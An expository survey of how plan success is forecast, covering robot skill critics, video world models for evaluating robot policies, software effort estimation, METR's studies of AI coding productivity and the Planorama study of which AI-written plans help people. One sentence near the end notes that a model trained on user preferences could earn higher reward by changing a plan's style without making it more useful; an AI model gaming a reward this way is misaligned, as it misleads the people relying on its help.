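The number of possible plans grows so quickly with their length that no robot can practise them all. A robot can instead learn how likely each step is to succeed and combine the forecasts. *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) does this for an arm with four skills: picking up, placing, pulling with a hook and pushing with a hook. Each skill has its own critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the chance that the skill works from state s with parameters a, such as the point at which to grasp. Reinforcement learning produces such critics because it estimates an action's expected reward, which equals the probability of success if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

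The success probability of a plan with H steps follows in three stages.

1. The plan succeeds only if every skill does. If r₁, …, r_H are the rewards, its success probability J is P(r₁ = 1, …, r_H = 1), given the starting state s₁ and the chosen parameters a₁, …, a_H.
2. Nobody knows the later states in advance, so a learned model of the surroundings predicts them, and J is the average over the sequences of states that may occur.
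3. If the success of each skill depends only on its parameters and the state in which it starts, the joint probability for a given sequence of states is a product of the skills' separate probabilities. Therefore

J = E[Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)],

where E is the average over the predicted states. Strictly, these should be the states that follow successful steps. Otherwise a dropped cup would count twice, once against the grasp and again against the carrying.

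If the steps are independent, ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.95 give the plan a success probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Small errors in the critics' estimates also multiply. If the critics put each step at 0.97, the forecast rises to 0.74. Agia and colleagues explain that they don't simply add the scores because a plan with nine certain steps and one impossible step would get the same total, 9, as a plan with ten steps at 0.9. The first plan cannot succeed, but the second has a 35% chance.

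Dependence between steps can greatly change a plan's chance of success. If each of the ten steps again succeeds in 95% of attempts, but they always fail together because the gripper is faulty in one attempt out of twenty, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Given only the success rate of each step, the plan's chance of success could therefore be anywhere between 50% and 95%.

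The formula for J accounts for how one step affects the next when that effect appears in the predicted state. In one of the tasks, the robot must pick up a hook and use it to pull a block within reach, and how it holds the hook determines whether it can reach the block. Suppose gripping the hook in the middle works 99% of the time, but the pull that follows works only 20% of the time. Gripping the end works 90% of the time, and the pull that follows also works 90% of the time. A robot that looks only at the next step will grip the middle and have about a 20% chance of getting the block. Multiplying the probabilities of both steps shows that gripping the end gives it an 81% chance. A hidden fault that affects every step is harder to handle, because it may not appear in the state.

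Agents can use the same calculation to rehearse several plans before acting. *Deep Affordance Foresight* (Xu, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that samples many candidate plans and uses a learned model to predict how each would change the scene. For each plan, the agent multiplies the predicted chances that the steps will be executable, then acts on the plan with the highest result. The model only has to generate a compact description of the future from which the agent can predict which actions will be possible, not a full picture. The agent learned to make both kinds of prediction by trial and error, on tasks that included using a hook and serving tea and coffee in a simulated kitchen.

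STAP trains each skill separately, then combines them for tasks none of them was trained on. Agia and colleagues tested it in simulation on nine tasks of 4 to 10 steps, with 100 arrangements of the objects for each. On six tasks, it matched or beat skills that the older method had trained directly on the test task. On two simpler tasks, plans chosen by multiplying the critics' scores succeeded nearly as often as plans chosen by trying candidates in the full physics simulator, and choosing them was about 10,000 times faster.

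The critics were unreliable when objects lay in positions the skills had not been trained on, such as tipped over or behind the robot. Agia and colleagues therefore estimated how uncertain each critic was and discarded the plans with the most uncertain forecasts. This greatly improved results on a packing task with such objects, but slightly reduced success on a hook task, where the robot had succeeded 97% of the time without it. Agia's 2026 dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, extends the approach to tasks described in ordinary language and also develops monitors that detect signs of failure while the robot is acting.

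### Rehearsal in generated video

Many recent robots work without a written plan. A policy, usually a neural network, receives camera images and an instruction and returns the next movements. Testing a policy on real robots is laborious. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. A conventional simulator avoids this work, but someone has to build every object and room in it.

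A video world model can replace the simulator. Trained on recordings, it generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movement. The policy uses the generated images to choose another movement, the world model generates the images that follow, and the loop continues until the attempt is over. A language model that can interpret video then judges the result. The rehearsal can reveal consequences of what the world model has already learned, but it adds no new observations of the world.

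Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested eight policies in this way. They trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms, and compared its results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials of the same policies. Each rehearsal started from the first images of a real trial and lasted 30 seconds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded progress on the task from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 rehearsals, the policies' results correlated at 0.989 with the leaderboard. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970, about what it would be if two rankings of eight differed only by a swap of one pair of neighbours. The rehearsals took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips, or under a minute and a half each.

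The rank correlation fell to 0.922 when the judge recorded only success or failure instead of grading partial progress. Objects sometimes vanish from generated video, so a policy may pick up the right object and then have nothing to put down. A success-or-failure score counts this as the policy's failure, whereas a progress grade gives credit for the part before the error.

The researchers also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and other places where robots are hard to test. The results still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, so the new settings hardly changed the predicted differences between policies. But the leaderboard contains no trials in spacecraft or mines, so the correlation cannot show whether the predictions are right for those settings.

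In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a world model called HF-WM on six policies from RoboArena, using the same 90 sessions for each. GPT-5 judged whether the robot in each generated video had completed the task, and the predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. The world model received the first images and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not respond to the generated video. The description suggests that these actions were recorded in the real sessions. If so, they contain information about how each session went. For example, if a robot missed a cup and reached for it again, the recording would include the second reach. The model would then be reconstructing an attempt from its recorded actions, which is easier than forecasting it.

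### What a correlation across policies leaves open

A simulator can forecast single attempts poorly even when its average results have a correlation close to 1 with the real averages. For example, a simulator could have the right success rate for each of six policies but decide every attempt by a random draw unrelated to the real attempt. The table shows how often a simulated attempt would end the same way as the real one, and how often someone would be right by always predicting the policy's more common result.

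| Policy's success rate, real and simulated | Simulated attempt matches the real one | Naming the more common result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Average | 56% | 65% |

With 500 attempts per policy, roughly as many as Jeon and colleagues simulated, this useless forecaster of single attempts would typically show a correlation of about 0.98, because averaging over many attempts removes the individual errors. Jeon and colleagues did find that the correlation rose as they added more trials. The correlation therefore cannot show whether their world model predicts single attempts better than chance, though its videos did reproduce some policies' characteristic mistakes, such as choosing the wrong object.

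The tests also used few policies, which makes their correlations uncertain. If we treat the six policies in the HF-WM test as a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.983 runs from about 0.85 to almost 1. For RoboWorld's eight policies, the interval starts at about 0.94. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted half the true success rate for every policy would still have a correlation of 1.

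More important for a critic of plans, both tests compared executors, to find which of several policies performs best over many tasks. A critic has to decide which of two plans works better for the same task. A forecaster can be excellent at ranking policies and still do no better than guessing when it compares plans, just as a teacher who knows which pupils are strongest may not know which explanation will help them.

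Ma and colleagues came closer to testing individual forecasts. Their benchmark, WMBench, pairs real robot trials on eight tasks with rehearsals that start from the same images. Three people graded each rehearsal from 0 to 3. A rehearsal received 2 or 3 if it ended the same way as the real trial and 0 or 1 if it did not, with the higher grade in each pair going to more realistic videos. A world model cannot score well just by getting average success rates right. Perfect agreement may still be impossible, because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time from nearly the same start.

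### Invented successes and other faults

World models learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding, since people usually record demonstrations to show a robot what to do. As a result, the models tend to predict success for actions that fail. For example, a model may predict that the object ends up in the gripper when the real grasp missed. This is a serious fault in a model used to forecast whether plans will succeed, because its main use is to reject plans that will fail.

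Tu and colleagues tested world models on 100 successful attempts from DROID and 100 failed ones from real robots. A separate network inferred the robot's actions from each generated video, and the researchers compared these with the actions the world model had received. Among the older models, OSCAR followed actions most closely, but its error was 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures. HF-WM's error was nearly the same on both (0.328 and 0.336).

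The researchers altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by reopening the gripper after it had closed or shifting the path of the hand. No recordings showed the results of these altered actions, so they trained HF-WM using reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for following the actions and one for obeying physics. With only the physics reward, HF-WM tended to generate almost motionless scenes or plausible movements that contradicted the actions. With only the action reward, the robot moved correctly but objects behaved implausibly. The researchers also replaced the task descriptions with a fixed sentence, because they found that a world model may generate what the words describe instead of what the actions would cause.

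Some world models largely ignore the actions they are given, which makes them useless for comparing policies. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the arm in a generated video followed the real arm's path, with higher scores for closer matches. A model that received no actions scored 0.158. Adding the actions through cross-attention, a standard way to condition a video generator, raised the score only to 0.162, while supplying them as maps aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. Ordinary measures of video quality can hide this problem. For example, a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, and background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human grades in WMBench.

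Errors also accumulate, because each generated segment becomes the starting point for the next. Over 40 seconds, several general video models began convincingly but then lost the camera's viewpoint or changed one object into another. Short clips are therefore a poor guide to how well a world model will forecast a long task.

The judge is another source of error. When Ma and colleagues asked an off-the-shelf model to rate how realistically robots and objects interacted, its ratings correlated slightly negatively with human grades (−0.11). A judge they trained on human grades exactly matched people's grades on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Even a forecast that needs no new executions therefore relies on people to check and train its judge.

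### How far the robot results carry over to people

A robot arm is convenient to learn from because it changes little between attempts, its cameras can record whether a tower stood, and it can usually clear the table and start again. Noseworthy and colleagues needed 400 executions for one arm and one kind of task. Balepur and colleagues collected more than ten times as many in their user study, but these covered many plans and people with different skills. The robot result is therefore weak evidence of how many executions a critic of plans for people would need.

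People can also retry a failed step, so one failure doesn't necessarily end the plan. If someone notices every failure and can make one independent second try at each step, the success rate of each step rises from 95% to 99.75%. A ten-step plan then succeeds about 98% of the time, well above the 60% predicted by multiplying the success rates of single attempts. To rehearse advice the way RoboWorld rehearses movements, developers would need a believable simulated person, which no video model of a robot arm provides.

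The methods for using an imperfect forecast carry over more easily than the forecasts do. Developers could rank candidate plans and test the highest-ranked ones on people, as Ansari and colleagues rank grasps before the motion planner checks them. They could also train several critics and pay people to follow the plans for which the critics make confident but conflicting predictions, because those results would be the most useful for training the critics.

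## The view that informed judgement, corrected by past records, is good enough

Software companies have long estimated how much work a project will take before it starts, and the client or employer uses the estimate to decide whether to go ahead. The plan is a list of features and activities, a team of programmers carries it out, and it usually counts as a success if the team finishes within the estimate. No company can afford to build every system twice to compare plans, so most rely on judgement. Defenders of this practice admit that the estimates are often wrong, but argue that the errors are regular enough to correct. If a company's projects typically take 20% more work than expected, it can add 20% to the next estimate without modelling every task or simulating the team.

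### Formulas fitted to past projects

Some estimators use a formula that turns a description of the project into an amount of work. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 completed projects. Its basic version, for small teams doing familiar work, is

E = 2.4 × S^1.05,

where S is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code and E is the effort in person-months (one person working for one month). For 32,000 lines, 32^1.05 is about 38, so the effort is about 91 person-months. Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the size to 64,000 lines more than doubles the effort, to about 189 person-months.

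The formula still needs a good deal of judgement. The estimator has to guess how many lines the unwritten program will have and decide what type of project it is. For software that has to work within tight hardware and operating constraints, Boehm replaced 2.4 and 1.05 with 3.6 and 1.20, which gives 230 person-months for the same 32,000 lines. Magne Jørgensen's *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (2007) points out that an expert's over-optimism can enter a formula through such inputs. The exponent is also in doubt. His *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) reports that most studies suggest large projects need less work per unit of size than small ones, while practitioners tend to believe the opposite, and that the studies' results seem to depend on the method of analysis.

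### Estimates from experts

Most companies ask experienced people instead of using formal models. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, covers three surveys from New Zealand and the Netherlands in which 62% to 86% of organisations relied on expert judgement and 13% to 26% used formal cost models.

An expert can estimate top-down, from the project as a whole, or bottom-up, from a list of activities. If the last online shop took 20 person-months and the new one also needs payment by invoice, the top-down estimate might be 23. The bottom-up estimate might be 19, made up of 5 person-months for the catalogue, 4 for the basket, 6 for payment and 4 for testing. The list shows where the work lies, but it omits whatever nobody thought of, such as moving customer records from the old shop. The top-down figure allows for some forgotten work because the last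 project's total included work that nobody had foreseen. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* recommends making both estimates independently of each other.

Groups often estimate tasks using a procedure called Planning Poker. Each developer privately chooses a numbered card, everyone reveals their cards at once, and the group discusses the differences until it agrees. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) cites a figure of five to ten minutes per task. Choosing in private stops people from copying the first number they hear, which matters because averaging only cancels errors that differ. If a task takes 100 hours and three people estimate 60, 80 and 130, their average of 90 is closer than any of the three. But if all three have heard that the client hopes for 60, their estimates will probably be too low, and so will the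 average.

### How accurate the estimates are

Moløkken and Jørgensen concluded that 60% to 80% of software projects exceed their budget or schedule, with average overruns of 30% to 40%. They doubted the often-quoted average overrun of 89% from the Standish Group, a consultancy that refused to explain how it had chosen its projects. Standish's questionnaire also seemed to force managers to record early finishes as overruns of less than 20%. In a 2014 article, Jørgensen put the average overrun at about 30% and found little improvement since the 1980s.

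Formulas have not done clearly better than experts. In the 16 studies that Jørgensen reviewed in 2007, experts' estimates were more accurate on average in ten and formulas' in six. The experts' lead is narrow, because the six studies of real projects split evenly and none showed a large difference. In an earlier review of 15 studies, Jørgensen found that five favoured experts, five favoured formulas and five showed no difference. The design of the experiments explained much of the disagreement. Experts were more accurate in all four experiments where the formula had not been fitted to the organisation's own data. Formulas did at least as well in all four experiments where it had been, but the human estimators there were students or had to work from unfamiliar project descriptions.

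Experts usually do worse than this in other fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of clinical prediction and found that statistical formulas usually beat the clinicians. Jørgensen suggests that software differs because the relation between a project's size and the effort it takes is less stable than the biology behind a diagnosis, and because experts know things the formula leaves out, such as which programmer has already solved a similar problem. A critic that sees only the text of a plan lacks that knowledge.

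### Why estimates are usually too low

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to forecast their own work optimistically even when they know that similar work has overrun. They explained that people focus on the details of the case at hand and overlook how similar cases turned out. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea in 1994 on 37 students finishing a thesis. On average, the students predicted they would need 34 days, or 49 in the worst case, and they took 56.

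People are more realistic about other people's work than about their own. In his review of expert estimation, Jørgensen attributes this to people imagining the steps when they plan their own task, but recalling how long such tasks have taken when they judge someone else's. He therefore repeats the advice that a plan's author should not estimate its chance of success.

Estimators are also easy to mislead. They move their estimates towards the client's budget if they know it, and they estimate lower when a request calls the project "small and simple". Jørgensen reports that researchers have found no reliable way to undo this influence, so the best protection is to remove such information before the estimator sees it.

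Competition for contracts would also cause underestimates even if nobody were optimistic. Suppose five firms bid for a project that would cost any of them 100, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 77, so if the client always accepts the lowest bid, projects will cost about 30% more than the winner estimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is consistent with Jørgensen's observation that companies developing software for their own use show no general tendency to underestimate.

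The size of this error depends on the number of bidders. With two firms instead of five, the lower estimate averages about 89 and the overrun is only 13%. A correction based on contests between two firms would therefore be too small for contests between five. The same problem arises when someone chooses the plan with the highest forecast from a list, because that forecast is likely to be too high by a larger amount when the list is longer.

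### Correcting a forecast with past records

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's explanation into a procedure called reference class forecasting. His 2008 article on the method, which Jørgensen cites, sets out three steps:

1. Find a group of completed projects similar to the new one.
2. Work out how far their actual costs exceeded the estimates.
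3. Use this distribution to adjust the new estimate.

One of the earliest uses of past records to correct an estimate was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, with a basic cost estimate of £255 million. Half of the comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and one in five by more than 57%. On that record, the tram line needed a budget of £357 million to have an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million to have an 80% chance. The planners' own total, including an allowance for risk, was £320 million.

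The same reasoning turns an estimate of effort into a success probability. Let R be actual effort divided by estimated effort. As an illustration, suppose a company's records show that R is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1.2 and a spread of 0.4 (the standard deviation of the logarithm). If the budget is b times the estimate, the chance of staying within it is

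P = Φ((ln b − ln 1.2) / 0.4),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the budget equals the estimate, b is 1, the fraction is −0.46 and the chance of success is about 32%.

| Budget as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of staying within it |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 32% |
| 1.20 | 50% |
| 1.50 | 71% |
| 1.68 | 80% |
| 2.00 | 90% |

These invented numbers resemble the survey results. About 68% of the projects overrun. The median overrun is 20%, but the average is 30% because a few projects run very late.

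The correction can bring predicted probabilities closer to actual success rates, but it can't make them better at distinguishing projects that will succeed from those that will fail, because it gives the same probability to every project with the same budget margin. Individual estimators' records help a little to tell such projects apart. Jørgensen's 2007 review describes a study of twenty experienced software professionals in which comparing two people's past errors identified which of them would be more over-optimistic on future tasks 68% of the time.

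Records can also correct overconfidence. When software professionals give a range that should contain the actual effort 90% of the time, it does so only 60% to 70% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on the estimate, the ranges would need to be 1.6 to 2 times as wide to reach 90%. Jørgensen advises companies to calculate ranges from past errors instead of asking experts for a minimum and a maximum.

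An estimate can affect the result it predicts, which makes past records harder to interpret. A team given too little time may cut quality to meet the target, while a team given too much may let the work expand to fill it. Finishing within the estimate is therefore an imperfect sign that the plan was good.

### Learned estimates of story points

Many programming teams estimate tasks in story points, a relative measure that combines the amount of work with its complexity and uncertainty. A five-point task should need more effort than a three-point one, but a point has no fixed value in hours, and its meaning can differ between teams. Public project records contain tens of thousands of these estimates from Planning Poker sessions, and researchers have used them to train predictors.

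The most influential predictor, Deep-SE, reads a task's title and description with two kinds of neural network and returns a number of points. Morakot Choetkiertikul and colleagues trained and tested it on 23,313 tasks from 16 open-source projects, and reported that it beat simpler methods. In 2022 Vali Tawosi, Rebecca Moussa and Federica Sarro repeated the work with additional data and found that Deep-SE was significantly better than always guessing the median in only 8 of 42 comparisons. Maha and colleagues left a later predictor, built on the language model GPT-2, out of their comparison because a replication had found a bug that made its results unreliable.

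Newer language models can estimate story points without being trained for it. Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested four small or older models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the same 16 projects. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and the teams' averaged 0.35 to 0.41, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for predictors trained on 80% of each project's data. Giving the models five examples from the project, chosen to cover its range of points, raised the best results to about 0.45. The tasks had been public for years, so the models may have seen some in training.

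The models also ordered pairs of tasks by size more accurately when they estimated each task separately (59% to 74% correct) than when they compared the two directly (56% to 63%). People usually find comparisons easier, so the easiest question for a human judge may not be the best one for a learned critic.

A predictor that matches story points has learned to reproduce the judgement a team makes before starting work. This does not show that the judgement was right, because the data contain no record of how long the tasks took. If a team habitually underestimates testing, a perfect predictor of its story points will do the same. A reward model trained on preferences has a similar limitation. Teams can partly correct for errors in their story points by counting how many points they complete in each work cycle, but they can only do this after they have done some of the work.

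### Forecasts of how much AI tools would help

Records of overruns are also of little use for judging helpfulness, because they don't compare one way of working with another. In a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Becker, Rush and colleagues compared work with and without AI tools and collected forecasts of the result (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

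The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| Forecast or result | Change in completion time with AI |
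|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The outside experts knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate answers. Like experts who judge research proposals, they had to predict an experiment's result from its description. The programmers had done the work themselves, but after the study they still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time.

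Yet the same programmers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. They could judge the difficulty of a task but not the effect of using AI. A critic that only recognised which requests are hard would have the same weakness.

Screen recordings showed work that the forecasters had overlooked. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found signs that the programmers' familiarity with their projects left less for AI to add, and that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, so the slowdown may not apply to beginners or new projects. The average slowdown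 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time.

### What METR has reported since

METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to work without AI. The data covered 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

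Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving was larger. Carrying out a plan therefore also gives a biased answer if people can avoid the condition they expect to be worse.

A survey is cheaper, but it again relies on people's judgement. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made its staff more realistic, but they may have overcorrected.

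METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had an AI model, so the study measures the benefit of having a better assistant rather than of having one at all.

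These changes make it harder to correct forecasts with past records. In the first trial, programmers forecast that a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119, or 1.57 times the forecast. If the ten returning programmers had again forecast a 24% saving and METR had multiplied the forecast time by 1.57, the corrected forecast would have been a 19% slowdown. That is 37 percentage points from the measured saving of 18%, while the uncorrected forecast would have been 6 points away. The second measurement is too uncertain to give the exact error, but old records can clearly mislead when the tools change this quickly. A company that keeps building similar software with similar staff can use its records for years, but developers who want to forecast how much a new AI model's plans will help people would have to keep collecting new results.

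## The view that only the people who follow a plan can show whether it helps

Project estimators can check their judgement against how long the work took, but developers who train language models on preferences have no record of how people fared with the models' advice. Balepur and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful requires results from real use, because many of a plan's flaws appear only when someone carries it out. Their evidence comes from Planorama, a website they built where the same people chose between plans and then followed them.

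*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) had already tested AI-written plans on people, using Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which coloured blocks must be stacked in a given order. Only about 3% of the plans that language models of the time wrote on their own were correct, but people who started from a model's suggestion wrote correct plans modestly more often than people without one. That study tested whether a suggestion helps at all, whereas Balepur and colleagues tested which of two plans helps more, which is what a critic would have to predict.

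### How the Planorama study worked

The researchers collected 150 multi-step maths word problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions. They chose questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, then corrected any ambiguous wording and any wrong answers in the answer key. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans of about three steps. The researchers instructed the model to make the plans differ and never to reveal the answer or any intermediate result.

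A typical attempt went as follows.

1. The user read the question and both plans, and picked the plan that seemed likelier to lead to a quick and correct answer, or declared a tie.
2. The website assigned one of the two plans at random, whatever the user had picked.
3. The user followed that plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia.
4. The website recorded the time taken and whether the first answer was right.

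Random assignment matters because stronger users might favour certain plans and, if allowed to choose, make those plans look more helpful than they are. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons between plans and carried out plans 4,388 times. A third of the users skipped the comparison step and did about as well as the rest, so comparing the plans first had little effect on the results.

The study is weaker evidence on how much a plan helps compared with no plan. Users could write their own plan instead, and those who did were slower and less accurate. But they chose to write their own, so they may have differed from the other users in skill or confidence.

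### Separating a plan's difficulty from a user's skill

When only a few users follow each plan, one plan may happen to go to better problem-solvers. Balepur and colleagues used item response theory to correct for this.

1. They treated each question together with one of its plans as a separate test item, which gave 600 items.
2. They gave each user j a skill θⱼ, and each item i a difficulty βᵢ and a discrimination γᵢ, which says how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones.
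3. They modelled the chance of a correct first answer with the logistic formula

   P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

4. They estimated all the skills and difficulties together from the whole set of results. The plan whose item had the lower difficulty counted as the more helpful of the pair.

A user whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, the chance rises to 73% if the user's skill is one point above the difficulty.

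Suppose plan A goes to users with a skill of 1, who are right 73% of the time, and plan B goes to users with a skill of −1, who are right 50% of the time. The formula gives plan A a difficulty of 0 and plan B a difficulty of −1, so a user with a skill of 0 would be right 50% of the time with plan A and 73% with plan B. Plan B is therefore more helpful, even though plan A has the better raw average. Users' skills are inferred from their results on other questions. The question's difficulty affects both items equally, so the difference between them comes from the plans.

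The model also uses this difficulty to predict speed, with correct answers taking longer when the difficulty is high relative to the user's skill. The researchers ignored the time of wrong answers because little can be learned about a plan from a quick failure. When they fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's attempts, it predicted the accuracy of the remaining attempts nearly as well, but their times much less well. They repeated the main comparison using accuracy alone, time alone and simple averages, and reached the same conclusion each time.

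### How often each method picked the more helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues compared these results with four easier ways of choosing a plan. The first was to choose the plan that most users preferred. The second was to have GPT-4o read both plans and predict which would help a person more. The third was to have an AI agent built on GPT-4o carry out both plans with similar tools, and to predict that the plan that worked better for the agent would also work better for people. The fourth was to use six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of such models.

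| Method | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o judge | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4o agent carrying out both plans | 57% | 63% |
| Six reward models, lowest to highest | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% |

Ties count as half. The figures imply that most users preferred the more helpful plan for 152 of the 300 questions and the less helpful one for 129, with 19 ties. A gap that large would often occur by chance.

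With 150 questions per subject, the standard error of each percentage is about 4 points, so random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%. The agent's 63% on trivia is clearly above that range. The judge's 59% and the best reward model's 60% on maths are only just above it, and with this many methods, one or two scores would probably fall outside the range by luck. The GPT-4o judge's small lead over the users could also be due to chance.

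On trivia, the reward models matched the users' preferences 63% of the time on average but picked the more helpful plan only 52% of the time, as one would expect of models trained on preferences. On maths the two averages were close, at 58% and 56%. The reward models did worst at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, where they were right only about 40% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random.

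The website ignored users' choices when it assigned plans, so the researchers could test whether people know what suits them personally, even if the majority is wrong about what helps most users. Users who received the plan they had picked were about as accurate and as fast as users who received the other one. Learning each user's taste would therefore not have closed the gap between what users prefer and what helps them.

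### Why readers misjudge plans

One trivia question was about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team, originated. Most users preferred a plan to find the sport's country of origin in a single search. When a user tried this, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about a competition called Super Smash. The other plan split the work into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. The text of the first plan contained no errors, so a reader would have had to know how this search tool would respond to foresee the failure.

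The wording of plans also misled people. For a question that involved a notable work by the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan had users look for his major films, and the other had them look for his biggest box office hit. Users preferred the second plan, but the search tool sent five of them to the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. Two-thirds of the second plan's users answered correctly, compared with all of the first plan's users.

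People also preferred familiar methods. In one maths problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and users had to find how many three-point shots she makes per game. Most preferred to work with totals for all 15 games and divide at the end. The other plan was to divide first, which gives 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9, or three three-point shots. Both methods are correct, but only 30% of users succeeded when working with totals, compared with 100% when dividing first.

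Balepur and colleagues looked for general patterns by testing whether five surface features could predict the results: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of words and readability. The table shows the share of the variation these features explained, adjusted for the number of features. A value near zero means they explained almost none of it.

| What the features had to predict | Maths | Trivia |
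|---|---|---|
| Preferences of the judge and reward models | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Preferences of users | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness to users | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, while on trivia the models preferred plans with more steps. Fewer steps did help users on trivia, but no feature predicted helpfulness on maths. A model trained on these preferences could therefore earn a higher reward by changing a plan's style without making the plan more useful. Random variation in the helpfulness results lowers the figures in the bottom row, so the true contrast may be smaller than it appears.

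Balepur and colleagues' analysis of 100 failures with the least helpful plans needs similar care. Most of these failures came from people carrying out correct steps badly. In one, the plan said to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six letters instead of seven. The researchers conclude that a correct plan is not necessarily helpful, and that simpler or clearer steps might prevent such slips. But they selected these plans because people did badly with them. A good plan could have made the list because a few users happened to slip, so finding slips among its failures does not by itself show that the plan was at fault.

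### How noisy results limit a critic's measured accuracy

About seven executions per plan are too few to identify the better plan reliably. Suppose one plan leads 80% of people to the right answer and the other 60%, and seven people follow each. The better plan will have more successes 71% of the time, the same number 16% of the time and fewer 13% of the time. Judged against this trial, with ties counted as half, even a critic that always picked the better plan would appear to be right only 79% of the time.

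| True success rates of the two plans | 7 people per plan | 30 people per plan | 100 people per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 79% | 96% | over 99% |
| 80% and 70% | 66% | 82% | 95% |

An appendix to the study gives somewhat higher averages of nine executions per maths plan and eight per trivia plan. Nine executions would raise the first figure only to about 82%. The real labels may be more reliable than these calculations imply because they are also based on completion times. The researchers ran their statistical model five times and got the same winner for every pair, but every run used the same data, so this agreement doesn't show that new users would produce the same winners. A better test would be to split each plan's users into two groups and see how often the same plan wins in both groups.

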